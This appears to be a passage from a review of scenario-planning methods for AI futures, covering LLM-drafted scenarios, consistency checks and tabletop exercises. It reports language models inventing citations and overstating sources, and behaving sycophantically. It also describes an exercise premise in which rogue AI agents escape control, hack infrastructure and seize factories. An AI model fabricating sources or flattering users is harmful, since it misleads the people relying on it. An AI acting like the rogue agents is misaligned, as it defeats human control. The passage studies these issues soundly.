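In *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, Persson, Amann and colleagues tried a third arrangement with ten managers of the municipal energy and waste company in Borås, Sweden. The managers split into two groups, and each group received a table of seven themes with two or three possible directions for each, such as cheap, unstable or expensive energy. The table allowed 288 combinations. Each group picked one direction per theme, and a facilitator typed the choices into ChatGPT and asked for a scenario about recycling. The facilitators refined the drafts with further prompts, and the groups discussed what each scenario would mean for the company.

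The two stories were fairly similar. Persson and colleagues attribute this to the similar inputs, and the groups had made the same choice on four of the seven themes. ChatGPT also did little more than turn its instructions into full sentences. For example, abundant, cheap energy in the prompt became "ample access to energy" in the story. Both drafts mostly describe conditions in 2045 and include little about the events leading there, so they lack much of what makes a scenario useful. They still gave the managers something to debate, since one draft presented as good news some developments that some of the managers had considered bad.

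*The Time Machine* describes a larger test of a similar method. Users enter a hypothesis about the future and up to four trends from a deck of 80 cards. GPT-4 then writes a scenario and lists the main challenges it raises. In six trials, 222 people working in 38 groups produced 198 scenarios. After each scenario, they answered yes or no to whether it had generated debate and whether it had contributed new ideas.

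| Trial | Participants | Scenarios | Generated debate | Contributed new ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Health and education | 25 | 32 | 47% | 52% |
| 2. Natural resources | 15 | 42 | 94% | 71% |
| 3. Inequality | 23 | 26 | 73% | 50% |
| 4. Problems of the healthcare system | 87 | 35 | 84% | 79% |
| 5. Digital care for older people | 44 | 52 | 77% | 69% |
| 6. Preventing predicted health problems | 28 | 11 | 82% | 100% |

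The developers improved the prompt after each of the first two trials. The debate figure rose sharply after the first change, but the topic and the participants also changed, so the prompt may have had little to do with the rise. In the last trial, health workers entered specific measures they might take, and every scenario gave them new ideas, which is encouraging, although there were only 11 scenarios. No trial included a group that discussed the same topic without the tool, or one that read scenarios written by people.

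### AI-assisted workshops against ordinary ones

In Wu's (2025) *Leveraging Generative AI for Expanding Strategic Thinking*, 32 managers from three Taiwanese firms took part in four-hour scenario workshops. A comparison group of ten worked with whiteboards and sticky notes. The other 22, in two workshops, used an assistant, built on Google's Gemini, that structured the brainstorming and wrote the scenarios.

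The managers who used AI rated their workshop higher than the other managers did for efficient use of time (4.41 on average, against 3.40) and for clear structure. They were also more satisfied with the insights (4.27 against 3.80). Wu reports a p-value of 0.040 for the difference in satisfaction, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear 4% of the time if the true averages were equal. But the p-value calculated from the printed averages and standard deviations is about 0.10. The evidence that managers were more satisfied with the insights is therefore weaker than the evidence that they preferred the process.

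Wu also counted what each workshop produced. The two AI workshops listed 23 and 28 drivers and 11 and 14 strategic options, while the ordinary one listed 14 drivers and 7 options. All three wrote three scenarios. The differences in drivers and options are large, but they come from comparing two workshops with one. Wu reports p-values of 0.055 and 0.088 for them, whereas the printed figures imply about 0.23 and 0.28. The firms also differed, and one with more talkative managers might have listed more items whatever tools it used. A longer list of drivers isn't necessarily better either, because an assistant can easily add unnecessary ones.

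The study also reports better strategic decisions with AI, but Wu measured these with a questionnaire right after the workshop. The managers could only say how good their decisions felt, because they did not yet know the outcomes.

### Machine futures and human futures

Another way to test quality is to have people judge scenarios without knowing who wrote them. Kozachek (2023), in *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4*, collected 1,080 scenarios about Europe from 238 reports by public institutions and shortened them to about a sentence each. The three models then wrote sets of the same size. Forty-two experts in foresight and AI judged a random sample blind, and on average they rated the human scenarios the least human-like.

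This shows that the models could imitate the style of a one-line scenario. It is little evidence about longer ones, because shortening the human scenarios removed most of the causes and details that separate a good scenario from a bad one. The models also had a weakness that the experts' ratings did not reveal. When Kozachek asked GPT-4 about Europe's ecology in 2030, 2040 and 2050, it answered each time that renewable hydrogen had become an important energy carrier. GPT-3.5 gave the same sentence for all three years. Those models are long out of date, but anyone can repeat the test on a current model before relying on it for a timeline.

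Mueller, Thoring and colleagues, in *Crafting Future Scenarios with the Help of AI*, compared GPT-4 with a human Delphi panel. In 2021, 20 experts had rated the likelihood of 23 scenarios about the future of offices on a scale from −2 to +2. Two years later the researchers had GPT-4 play 20 experts in the same fields. The two panels' average ratings correlated at 0.64 and fell on the same side of zero for 18 of the 23 scenarios. But the simulated experts agreed with one another far more, with an average standard deviation of 0.47 per scenario against 1.13 for the humans, and their average ratings were more extreme. A planner could easily mistake one model's opinion for a consensus of 20 specialists. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) replaces the human panel altogether.

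These experiments measured whether the stories seemed plausible, human-written or useful to readers. None checked a scenario against later events, so a model's forecasting accuracy needs separate tests.

### How RAND drafted its report

The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues describes in detail what it takes to check a model's work. It synthesizes research on forecasting AGI rather than presenting scenarios, but a scenario team could draft in the same way.

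The work ran from October to December 2025. The lead researcher wrote structured outlines, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, later joined by Claude Opus 4.5, turned them into drafts using what they had learned in training. The researchers then pointed out problems such as unclear arguments or missing context, the models proposed revisions, and the researchers accepted them or asked for more. The team repeated this dozens of times, adding recent publications as they went, and people did more of the reviewing in the later stages. Finally, every co-author independently checked every reference, partly with the help of models and partly without.

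The reviewers kept finding the same kinds of mistakes:

- Citations with the wrong year, quotations attributed to the wrong person, references to the wrong version of a paper, and papers that did not exist.
- Outdated facts, distinct concepts treated as one, and claims stated with more confidence than the source had.
- Points repeated in several sections, terms that changed meaning along the way, and claims without support.

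A search will usually reveal that a cited paper does not exist, but a reviewer has to read the source to notice that a model has changed "may" to "will". Sarma and colleagues saw no sign that the models' errors pushed their conclusions in any one direction, though they worried about blind spots that all the models might share. They believe that the process let a small team do more rigorous work faster. They do not report how many errors they found or how many hours they spent, so readers cannot tell whether drafting and checking took less time than writing without the models would have.

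RAND's reviewers could compare most claims with a source. Scenario writers have a harder job because no source exists for an event in 2035. A reviewer can confirm that a law mentioned in the story exists today, but has to judge whether a government would respond to a crisis by seizing an AI company.

### Invented facts

Earlier users had the same trouble with sources. In *Accelerating Future Scenario Development for Concept Design with Text Based GenAI ChatGPT* (2024), postgraduate design students used ChatGPT-3.5 to find social changes for their scenarios, then had to search for the evidence by hand. Unum and RAND dealt with the problem by going back to the original documents, which removed some errors, but neither reported how many remained.

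Draeger and Bevolo argue that invented content can be useful in foresight as creative material. This makes sense for the part of a scenario set in the future, where everything is invented anyway, but invented content is harmful in the part about the present. Readers can ask whether a Chinese AI law passed in 2031 is plausible, but if a model invents one passed in 2025, they will start from a false picture of the present and may never notice.

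### Similar stories from different models

Groups that consult the same experts can end up with similar scenarios, and so can groups that use language models, even if they use different models. How serious this risk is depends on how similar the models' answers are.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They measured similarity by converting every answer into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, which represents its meaning. The similarity of two answers with embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

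(a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A value of 1 means that the two point in the same direction. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. For the 25 models that Jiang and colleagues discuss in most detail, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river, and a smaller group of answers compared it to a weaver.

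Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20–32% scored above 0.8 for similarity. Shared topic and format therefore explain a good part of the effect but not all of it, because pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often.

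The critics also counted the metaphors directly. In 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% used the river and 13.6% the weaver, and many other images appeared a few times each. The models do lean heavily on one idea, as Jiang and colleagues claimed, but the answers do not form the two main clusters they described. Neither team collected answers from people, who might have chosen the river nearly as often because "time is a river" is an old cliché.

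Scenario teams could borrow one of the critics' measures, the effective number of ideas:

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that use idea i. If 85 of 100 drafts describe an arms race and five other plots appear in three drafts each, the formula gives about 1.9. The set contains six plots but has less variety than a set split evenly between two.

Neither study looked at scenario planning, and a scenario of several pages leaves more room for models to differ than a one-line metaphor does. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat agreement between Claude, GPT and Gemini as independent confirmation, and switching models may add less variety than a planner expects.

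Other remedies have had mixed results. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, a way of choosing words that is meant to give more varied text, but 61% of pairs still scored above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably raised the measured diversity, which is useful to planners because anyone can change a prompt. The specific list that Barnett and colleagues used also worked, in that GPT-4 depicted 39 of the 50 impacts. But people had written the list, so it could not lead the model to an impact that none of them had imagined.

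### Familiar plots and agreement with the user

Models also tend to produce certain kinds of story. Participants in the *Time Machine* trials noticed that the scenarios tended to be optimistic and to present technology as the solution. The developers added settings for location and level of optimism, with mixed results. All the stories about social cohesion that Barnett and colleagues kept involved some polarisation, including those meant to be about something else.

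Persson and colleagues suggest that models may miss real novelty because they build on existing text. They give Russia's invasion of Ukraine as an example of a shock that a scenario built this way might leave out. Human planners miss such shocks too. Users can easily address this by explicitly asking the model for a shock, but only if they think to do so.

A related problem is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. It matters particularly for scenarios because many are meant to challenge what managers believe, and some managers use ChatGPT to confirm their beliefs. None of the drafting experiments measured sycophancy directly, but some of the prompts were likely to encourage it. A model asked to make a scenario "more captivating" will try to do that, whether or not the scenario makes sense. The request to rewrite a story under a new law may also have led GPT-4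 to show the law succeeding.

Unum's request for arguments on both sides and Fazer's request for a second opinion are sensible precautions, but Ramirez and colleagues do not report whether the answers changed any scenario. A team could test its model by submitting the same draft twice, once as its own work and once as a rival's. If the model criticizes the draft much more harshly when it is presented as a rival's, the team should not put much trust in the model's praise.

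### Whose scenario is it?

Managers seldom act on a scenario they feel no connection to, so Persson and colleagues designed a workshop in which managers helped to create one. Six of the ten managers answered a survey afterwards. They tended to agree that helping gave them a sense of ownership and that ChatGPT had added value, but they were less sure that the method was clear.

Helping to create a scenario can also bias people towards it. Three of the six people who replied thought the scenario they had helped create captured the future best, and the researchers took this as a sign that there was no such bias. But with four scenarios to choose from, people choosing at random would have picked their own only a quarter of the time. Six answers are too few to show whether there was a bias.

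The managers in Borås listened to a presentation while ChatGPT wrote their scenarios. Persson and colleagues acknowledge that they replaced one black box, the expert who goes away and writes, with another. Having a model write the scenario loses one of the main benefits of writing it by hand, which is finding out what the writer cannot make believable. *AI 2027* gave up on a version with a long pause in AI development, but a model asked for such a story will write one.

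Unum's workshop avoided much of this problem because the participants had to work out the chain of events themselves before a model wrote the prose. This took preparation on 15 topics and a full day of their time, and AI shortened this part of the process the least.

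## Checking whether a scenario is consistent

A language model can write a smooth story around almost any combination of events, so somebody has to check that the events fit together. A careful reader can do this unaided for a scenario with three or four drivers, but hardly anyone can keep track of every relation among a dozen drivers that all affect one another. Planners therefore break the question into small judgements and use a computer to combine them.

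### Ruling out pairs

Morphological analysis, which the Centre for Future Generations used for its AI scenarios, is the simplest way to check consistency. Experts judge whether each level of one driver can coexist with each level of another. A computer then drops every combination that contains a pair they ruled out. Judging pairs takes much less work than judging whole combinations. Six drivers with five levels each, as in the British government's 2026 set, allow 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs of levels.

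Yes-or-no answers work well for outright contradictions but badly for tendencies. For example, the Centre removed every future with an arms race but no automated AI research. Such a race is possible, and a very narrow American lead might be enough to start one, but the rule excludes it whatever the values of the other seven drivers.

### Adding up the pressures

Cross-impact balance replaces the yes-or-no answers with scores. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) describes the method, which dates from 2001 and belongs to a family of techniques that began in 1968. Critics of the older techniques objected to complicated calculations built on rough expert judgements, but cross-impact balance needs only addition and comparison.

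Experts score how strongly each state of one driver promotes or hinders each state of every other driver, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). They score only direct effects, because the method accounts for indirect ones through the direct scores. For example, if fast AI progress leads to strict regulation only because it puts AI into more workplaces, experts score the effect of progress on deployment and the effect of deployment on regulation. Also scoring a direct effect of progress on regulation would count the same influence twice.

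To check a scenario, the planner takes each driver in turn and adds up the scores that the other drivers, in their current states, give to each of its possible states. The scenario is consistent if no driver has a state with a higher sum than its own:

Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l), for every driver j and every state l of that driver

Here zᵢ is the state of driver i in the scenario, and Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) is the score for that state's effect on state l of driver j. A tie counts as consistent.

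An invented example has three drivers: capability growth (fast or slow), regulation (strict or loose) and deployment (wide or narrow). The table shows how much each state promotes fast growth, strict regulation and wide deployment. The scores for slow growth, loose regulation and narrow deployment are the same numbers with opposite signs, because anything that promotes strict regulation, for example, hinders loose regulation.

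| State | Effect on fast | Effect on strict | Effect on wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | – | +2 | +2 |
| Slow | – | −1 | −1 |
| Strict | −1 | – | −1 |
| Loose | 0 | – | 0 |
| Wide | +2 | +1 | – |
| Narrow | −1 | −1 | – |

In the fast-strict-wide combination, fast capability growth scores −1 from strict regulation and +2 from wide deployment, a total of +1. Slow growth scores −1, so fast is the better-supported state. Strict regulation scores +2 and +1 from the other two drivers, a total of +3, and wide deployment scores +2 and −1, a total of +1. Every driver is in its best-supported state, so the scenario is consistent.

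The next table does the same for all eight combinations. A positive sum supports fast, strict or wide, and a negative one supports slow, loose or narrow.

| Combination | Sum for fast | Sum for strict | Sum for wide | Drivers in the wrong state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast, strict, wide** | +1 | +3 | +1 | None |
| Fast, strict, narrow | −2 | +1 | +1 | Capability, deployment |
| Fast, loose, wide | +2 | +3 | +2 | Regulation |
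| Fast, loose, narrow | −1 | +1 | +2 | All three |
| Slow, strict, wide | +1 | 0 | −2 | Capability, deployment |
| Slow, strict, narrow | −2 | −2 | −2 | Regulation |
| Slow, loose, wide | +2 | 0 | −1 | Capability, deployment |
| **Slow, loose, narrow** | −1 | −2 | −1 | None |

Only two combinations are consistent. Suppose one expert persuades the others that strict regulation hinders wide deployment much more than they thought, and they change that score from −1 to −3. In fast-strict-wide, the sum for wide then falls from +1 to −1, so the scenario is no longer consistent. No other combination becomes consistent, which leaves only slow-loose-narrow. One expert's opinion about one score has ruled out a future in which AI advances fast and spreads widely under strict rules. If they had changed the score to −2 instead, the sums would have tied and the scenario would have stayed consistent, so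 the result depends on a one-point difference on a seven-point scale.

Other errors, such as exaggerating every effect by the same factor, don't change the result. Weimer-Jehle proves that multiplying all the scores by the same positive number leaves the consistent scenarios unchanged. A team can also change each score in turn to find which ones alter the set of consistent scenarios, then focus its discussion on those.

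Adding the scores can hide a real contradiction, because enough support from other drivers can outweigh a strong negative score. The team can prevent this by forbidding some pairs outright. Sums also cannot express an effect that depends on two drivers together, such as regulation that slows deployment only when the public distrusts AI. Weimer-Jehle shows that extra drivers can solve this, but they make the table of scores longer.

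### How an inconsistent scenario changes

An inconsistent scenario is still useful, because the sums show which drivers the others would push into a different state. In fast-loose-wide, regulation is the only such driver, and tightening it produces a consistent scenario.

With the changed score of −3, fast-strict-wide is inconsistent and turns into slow-loose-narrow in three steps. Strict rules first narrow deployment. Capability growth then slows because it has lost the support of wide deployment. With slow growth and narrow deployment, little supports strict regulation, so it loosens. These steps explain what causes each change, which a two-by-two grid does not do.

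The order in which drivers change can affect the final scenario. Under the original scores, fast-strict-narrow has two drivers in the wrong state. If deployment changes first, the result is fast-strict-wide. If capability growth changes first, regulation loosens next and the result is slow-loose-narrow. Weimer-Jehle describes four rules for deciding which drivers to change. All four give the same consistent scenarios, but the number of starting combinations that lead to each one may differ, so planners should not treat that number as a probability.

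*Beyond Consistent Scenarios* (Ross, Gershenzon and Kleefeld, 2026) extends the method to measure how much effort it takes to move from one consistent scenario to another. Moving in one direction can take more effort than moving back. The paper applies the measure to five consistent scenarios of an energy transition. Such a measure would be useful to a government that wanted to leave a dangerous path in AI development, although the measure depends on the same expert scores.

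Scoring takes a lot of work. The Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025) describes a model of global crises with 11 drivers and 45 states, which allow 4.05 million combinations for 2040, very few of them stable. A model of that size can have up to roughly 1,800 scores. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* lists literature reviews, expert consultations and "experienced estimation" as possible sources for the scores. These sources differ greatly in quality.

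### One language model as the whole panel

Few experts have time to argue over 1,800 scores. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) uses a single language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to simulate the whole panel. Ross and Ross studied Germany's energy transition up to 2050, but they intend the method for other fields too.

The model played five experts in policy, technology, infrastructure, society and international affairs. They chose 15 drivers with three states each, which gives about 14 million possible combinations and requires 1,890 scores. For each score, the experts argued, agreed on a number and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. They had instructions to be critical and not to agree too quickly, but also to agree on one answer every time.

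A program then simulated the years from 2025 to 2050 in five-year steps, 10,000 times. In each run it drew the scores at random around the agreed values and added random shocks. The standard deviation of the scores started at 0.2 for the highest confidence rating and 1.5 for the lowest, and grew for later years. The confidence ratings affect how often a scenario is deleted. In the invented AI example, if only the score of −1 for strict regulation's effect on wide deployment varied, and followed a normal distribution, about 25% of runs would delete fast-strict-wide at the lowest confidence rating and almost none would at the highest.

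Next, the model played ten stakeholders, including industry and civil society, who chose one of four paths. Finally, it played three specialists who turned that path into figures such as a carbon price. The chosen path brings Germany close to net-zero emissions, but the stakeholders had instructions to prefer paths that did so by 2050, so their choice is not evidence that Germany will get there. On this path, climate policy becomes strict only in 2045, through a random step in the simulation that no event explains.

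Ross and Ross base their validation on openness. They kept more than 250,000 words of transcripts, so anyone can look up the argument behind a score. These transcripts would help a reviewer find bad reasoning, and human workshops seldom leave such a record. But a language model can write a sensible argument for a wrong score, and the paper does not compare the scores with those of a human panel or with past events. A useful test would be to have the model score a set of drivers that human experts had already scored, then count how many consistent scenarios the two sets of scores share.

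The simulated experts are not independent. They come from one model with one body of training data, they share the same background text, and they have to agree. In the study by Mueller and colleagues, GPT-4's 20 simulated experts differed from one another far less than 20 people did. A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the errors of n experts have an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as that of this many independent experts:

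n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For five experts and an illustrative correlation of 0.8, this gives about 1.2. Human experts who read the same reports also make related errors, and Ross and Ross rightly point out that dominant individuals can sway a workshop. They suggest having different models play the experts, which might help, but different models often give similar answers.

The 10,000 runs do not solve this problem. They reduce random variation in a share near 50% to about one percentage point either way, which makes the graphs look precise, but this margin does not account for possible errors in the model's scores or confidence ratings. For now, a simulated panel is most useful for drafting a table of scores that human experts then correct.

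### Searching for chains of events

Standard cross-impact balance finds combinations of driver values that fit together but does not show whether events could lead to them from the present. Polyscene, the program that Abdelwahed and colleagues presented in October 2026, starts from the present. Its users list the events that could happen, the conditions each event needs and the changes it makes. They also limit the number of events a scenario may contain. The program finds every combination of driver values that a permitted chain of events can reach within that limit and returns one chain for each.

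The chain must make sense as a story. Each deliberate act must serve the actor's aims, respond to something done to that actor, or prepare for another act that does either. Every act after the first must also connect to something earlier. An event that nobody chooses, such as an accident, must lead somebody to act. The story must change something the user cares about and end differently from how the user expects.

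Abdelwahed and colleagues demonstrate these rules on their simplified version of Shell's oil problem. There are 14 possible chains of at most three events, including an empty one, and only two become scenarios. In one, a war leads to an embargo, and in the other, the cartel splits and the economy grows. The program rejects a chain in which war breaks out, the cartel splits and the economy grows, because nobody reacts to the war. This requirement keeps stories tidy, but in real life unrelated events often happen at the same time.

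### The wars it found

For its main test, the program used 65 types of event, such as threats, sanctions and strikes, based on a standard catalogue for classifying news reports. It processed a week of machine-classified news from before 1 January 2021 and rated each pair of the six countries as neutral, tense, hostile or in conflict. The table gives one story for each of the five pairs that ended up at war in the program's output with a limit of five events.

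| Pair at war | How one of the program's stories goes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and Ukraine | Russia makes demands, Ukraine asks Iran for support and threatens Russia, and Russia attacks | Russia invaded in February 2022 |
| Iran and Israel | Israel masses forces and strikes Iran | They exchanged strikes in April and October 2024 and in June 2025 |
| Iran and the United States | Iran masses forces and strikes first | The United States struck Iran in June 2025, and Iran fired at an American base |
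| Russia and the United States | Russia imposes sanctions, the United States asks Iran for support, Russia threatens it, and it strikes Russia | No war |
| Iran and Ukraine | Iran masses forces and strikes Ukraine | No war |

The program was better at identifying the pairs than at producing believable stories. For example, an American appeal to Iran for help against Russia satisfies every rule, but a diplomat would probably find it implausible. The program returns the first chain it finds for each outcome and does not look for the most believable one.

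Its complete outcomes have a mixed record too. From February 2022 until April 2024, the only war among the six countries was between Russia and Ukraine, which matches one of the eight scenarios. In June 2025 all three wars were under way at once for a few days, but no scenario included this, even when up to seven events were allowed.

The count of three correct pairs also depends on a generous definition of war, broader than the one the program was predicting. The program rated a pair as in conflict at the start only if there were at least 280 reported uses of force by each side in one week. When judging what happened later, Abdelwahed and colleagues counted any case in which both sides struck the other's forces or territory, so two days of strikes were enough. They say they used the historical record because the week of news behind the first rating cannot be read five years later.

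### Shipping hits and misses

The second test was about how trouble on four shipping routes might affect a company that depends on them. Its three yes-or-no drivers were whether the route was closed, whether ships had diverted, and whether the company had stopped production. For each route, the program returned three outcomes: closed, diverted, or both.

| Route | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
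| Suez | The container ship Ever Given blocked the canal in March 2021, and some ships diverted | In the set, but not counted because the researchers had used the event to set the program's thresholds |
| Suez | Ships began avoiding the Red Sea in December 2023 after attacks | Hit, but the story had a blocked canal as the cause |
| Suez | Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted European plants in January 2024 | Miss |
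| Panama | Drought reduced traffic from mid-2023, and Maersk moved some cargo by rail | Hit, but with the wrong cause and the wrong detour |
| Baltimore | A ship hit a bridge in March 2024, closing the port and diverting ships | Hit, with the closure and diversion in the right order |
| Hormuz | None of the three outcomes occurred by January 2026 | Three false alarms |

Excluding the Ever Given, three of the other 11 outcomes happened. This is weak evidence of skill, because the program returned the same three outcomes for every route: closed, diverted or both. A shipping manager who listed those three without using the program would have scored as well.

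Abdelwahed and colleagues blame the missed factory stops on the limit on the number of events, since a factory in the model could stop only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock. But the Suez set still had only three outcomes when they allowed seven events. The more basic problem is that the model counts each late delivery as one event, however long the delay, so one very late ship cannot stop a factory.

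### False alarms and hindsight

Four of the eight conflict scenarios contain a war that did not happen, and eight of the 11 shipping outcomes contain a disruption that never came. These are not necessarily failures for a planner. A company that prepares for a closed strait may be glad it did, even if the strait stays open, as long as preparing was cheap. A false alarm matters more when it is expensive to act on, as a false warning of war with Russia would be.

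Polyscene also produces false alarms by design. Every scenario has to differ from what the user expects, so the program leaves out the future in which nothing changes. On 1 January 2021, the expected outcome was that none of the 15 pairs would be at war. That remained true for almost 14 months, but the program could not include it in its set of scenarios.

Some of the errors come from the news data. The program rated Iran as hostile to Ukraine, possibly because of the dispute over the Ukrainian airliner that Iran had shot down a year earlier. That dispute was serious but hardly a step towards war. The calibration data also included 38 and 39 machine-recorded uses of force between China and the United States, although the two countries were not fighting.

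A more serious worry is that the modellers already knew what had happened. They took some sensible precautions, setting the conflict thresholds with news from 2020 and basing the shipping events on research published before 2021. But they chose the six countries after the events, and five of the six had fought. Three of the four shipping routes had also suffered well-known disruptions. The modellers also added facts that were not in the news, such as which countries could strike which others and which wanted to change the existing order. They dated these entries by period, but it is hard to describe the Russia of 2021 without being influenced by the invasion of 2022.

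A fair test would be easy to run. The researchers could freeze the model, publish its scenarios for the next five years and then check them against what happened. Someone else should choose the countries, and the researchers should compare the model's results with those from a simple list of hostile pairs. The program takes about eight seconds to produce a conflict set, so they could publish a new one every January.

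### Consistent does not mean likely

A consistency check removes contradictory scenarios, but it does not show how likely the remaining ones are. Two scenarios remain in the invented example, but that does not mean each has a 50% chance. Roponen points out that most cross-impact methods do not assign probabilities to scenarios, which limits their use in risk analysis. Planners who need probabilities have to estimate them separately and make sure the estimates do not contradict one another.

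Ross and Ross call consistency necessary but not sufficient for a coherent story, but an inconsistent scenario can still happen. Their own starting point, Germany in 2025, was real, yet it was not in balance according to the simulated experts' scores.

Similarly, the example's fast-loose-wide combination fails the consistency check, but it is a fair description of the United States in 2023, when AI was improving fast and spreading widely without a comprehensive federal law to regulate it. The scores suggest pressure for stricter rules, but not whether Congress will respond in one year or in 20. Transformative AI could arrive during such a period, and a planner who had deleted every inconsistent combination would have no scenario for it.

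Events that later happen can also look inconsistent beforehand, because the experts' scores reflect what they believe at the time. Early in 1939, most experts would have said that the hostility between Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union strongly hindered a pact, but the two countries signed one that August. Planners can allow for such surprises by keeping a second list of scenarios that narrowly failed the consistency check and asking what would have to be true for each to happen.

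## Testing scenarios and policies through role-play

In a tabletop exercise, participants play rival governments, companies or members of a crisis committee and respond to a scenario as it unfolds over a few hours. A person decides how each government reacts, whereas cross-impact balance represents its likely reaction as a score in a table.

An exercise usually starts with a briefing on the situation. Each player or team receives a role with its own aims and powers, discusses what to do and makes a move. The facilitator then adjudicates, deciding what happens as a result of the moves. Facilitators may follow rules, roll dice or rely on their own judgement. The next round starts from the new situation. After the final round, the players hold a debrief to discuss what they did and what they should have done.

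Designers of exercises about transformative AI handle these steps very differently. In Intelligence Rising, teams race to build the most powerful AI. RAND's "Day After" games mostly put players on a committee that must advise on a crisis. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, one player takes the role of the AI.

### A race between four teams

Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge first tried Intelligence Rising in 2017 as free-form role-play and gave it formal rules in 2019. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) review 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. A game usually had 8 to 12 players. Two teams played governments, typically the United States and China, and two played technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent.

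Each turn covers about two years. A team can take two policy actions of any kind, such as blockading Taiwan or opening research centres in Africa. It also divides its research capacity among projects on a "technology tree", a diagram of which advances depend on which others. Teams commit to their moves before seeing anyone else's and can keep some secret. The facilitator then works out the results, taking account of each team's budget and its scores for soft, military and cyber power. Dice settle many of the uncertain cases.

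The top of the tree is "radically transformative AI", which the designers compare to farming and the steam engine. A team that deploys it normally has to roll dice to find out whether the AI is safe.

Treaties show how the rules and the players interact. If the United States and China agree to slow down, the facilitator can secretly ask each party whether it will comply. Cheating is harder if the teams have put a lot of effort into verification. In the few games that produced such an agreement, at least one party usually cheated.

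Gruetzemacher and colleagues identified twelve recurring patterns. When research was public, the companies almost always raced. They spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but tended to leave their own safety research until late in the game. Governments mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared. The game's score for global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10, typically fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Theft of AI secrets was among the most common events, and in quite a few games the team in second place attacked the leader to stop it deploying its AI.

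Other events varied more. In about a third of the most recent games, competition over computing power led China to invade Taiwan and seize its chip factories. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games. Some groups paused development before reaching the top of the tree, and those games often went better. But no team that could deploy radically transformative AI delayed deployment because of safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

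These findings rest on limited records, because facilitators filled in the optional post-game form for only 17 of the 43 games. To prepare the study, the three facilitators reread their own forms and separately listed the patterns they remembered. A fourth researcher then led them in sorting the lists into groups. This procedure kept one facilitator's memories from shaping the others' first answers, but it produced phrases like "in most games" rather than counts.

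### Two hours on a crisis committee

RAND's games are much shorter and have almost no rules. In the standard version, 10 to 16 people meet for two hours and don't need to prepare. They play the Principals Committee, the group of senior officials that advises the American president on national security, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

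*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one such crisis. In the first turn, somebody has hacked vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. The players question an expert and discuss what to recommend, but nobody can tell them who did it. A week later in the story, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, are spreading around the world and are taking over factories. The players recommend a new response, then review their first one. Some groups also consider what could have prevented the crisis.

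All four groups wanted to know who was responsible, because the possible answers called for opposite responses. Players would treat it as an act of war if China had done it and try to deter further moves around Taiwan, but they wanted China's help to lock down networks if it was a rogue AI. Every group also wanted to strike back at the AI but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off an infected data centre to setting off electromagnetic pulse weapons.

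Only two groups chose to discuss how the public would react. In those groups, some players wanted civilians to destroy infected machines, while others feared this would wreck equipment the country needed. Players in only one group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the communication networks they planned to use to coordinate the response.

A notetaker at each session listened for the issues that players' decisions depended on, the capabilities they lacked and the plans they wished somebody had written. RAND analysts who had watched the sessions then compared the notes. This method makes it easy to combine many runs, but each exercise is likely to end in a list of things the government should build, because the notetakers were looking for unmet needs, including ones that players only implied.

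### The same format with other crises

RAND has used this format widely. Girven, one of the organisers, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in roughly the first year, totalling more than 1,400 hours of players' time. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now reports hundreds of simulations.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a game about a race to AGI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten runs of a game about AI-designed viruses, with 119 participants. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games played from April 2025 to May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir,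 van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions that RAND Europe and its partners, including the UK AI Security Institute, held in the same format in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet.

| Exercise | Runs | Premise | What players kept returning to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, then an American company says it has got there and asks for government support | Whether the technical claims are true, and whether being first brings a lasting advantage |
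| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack of unknown origin turns out to be the work of rogue AI agents | Who did it, and which machines the government can shut down |
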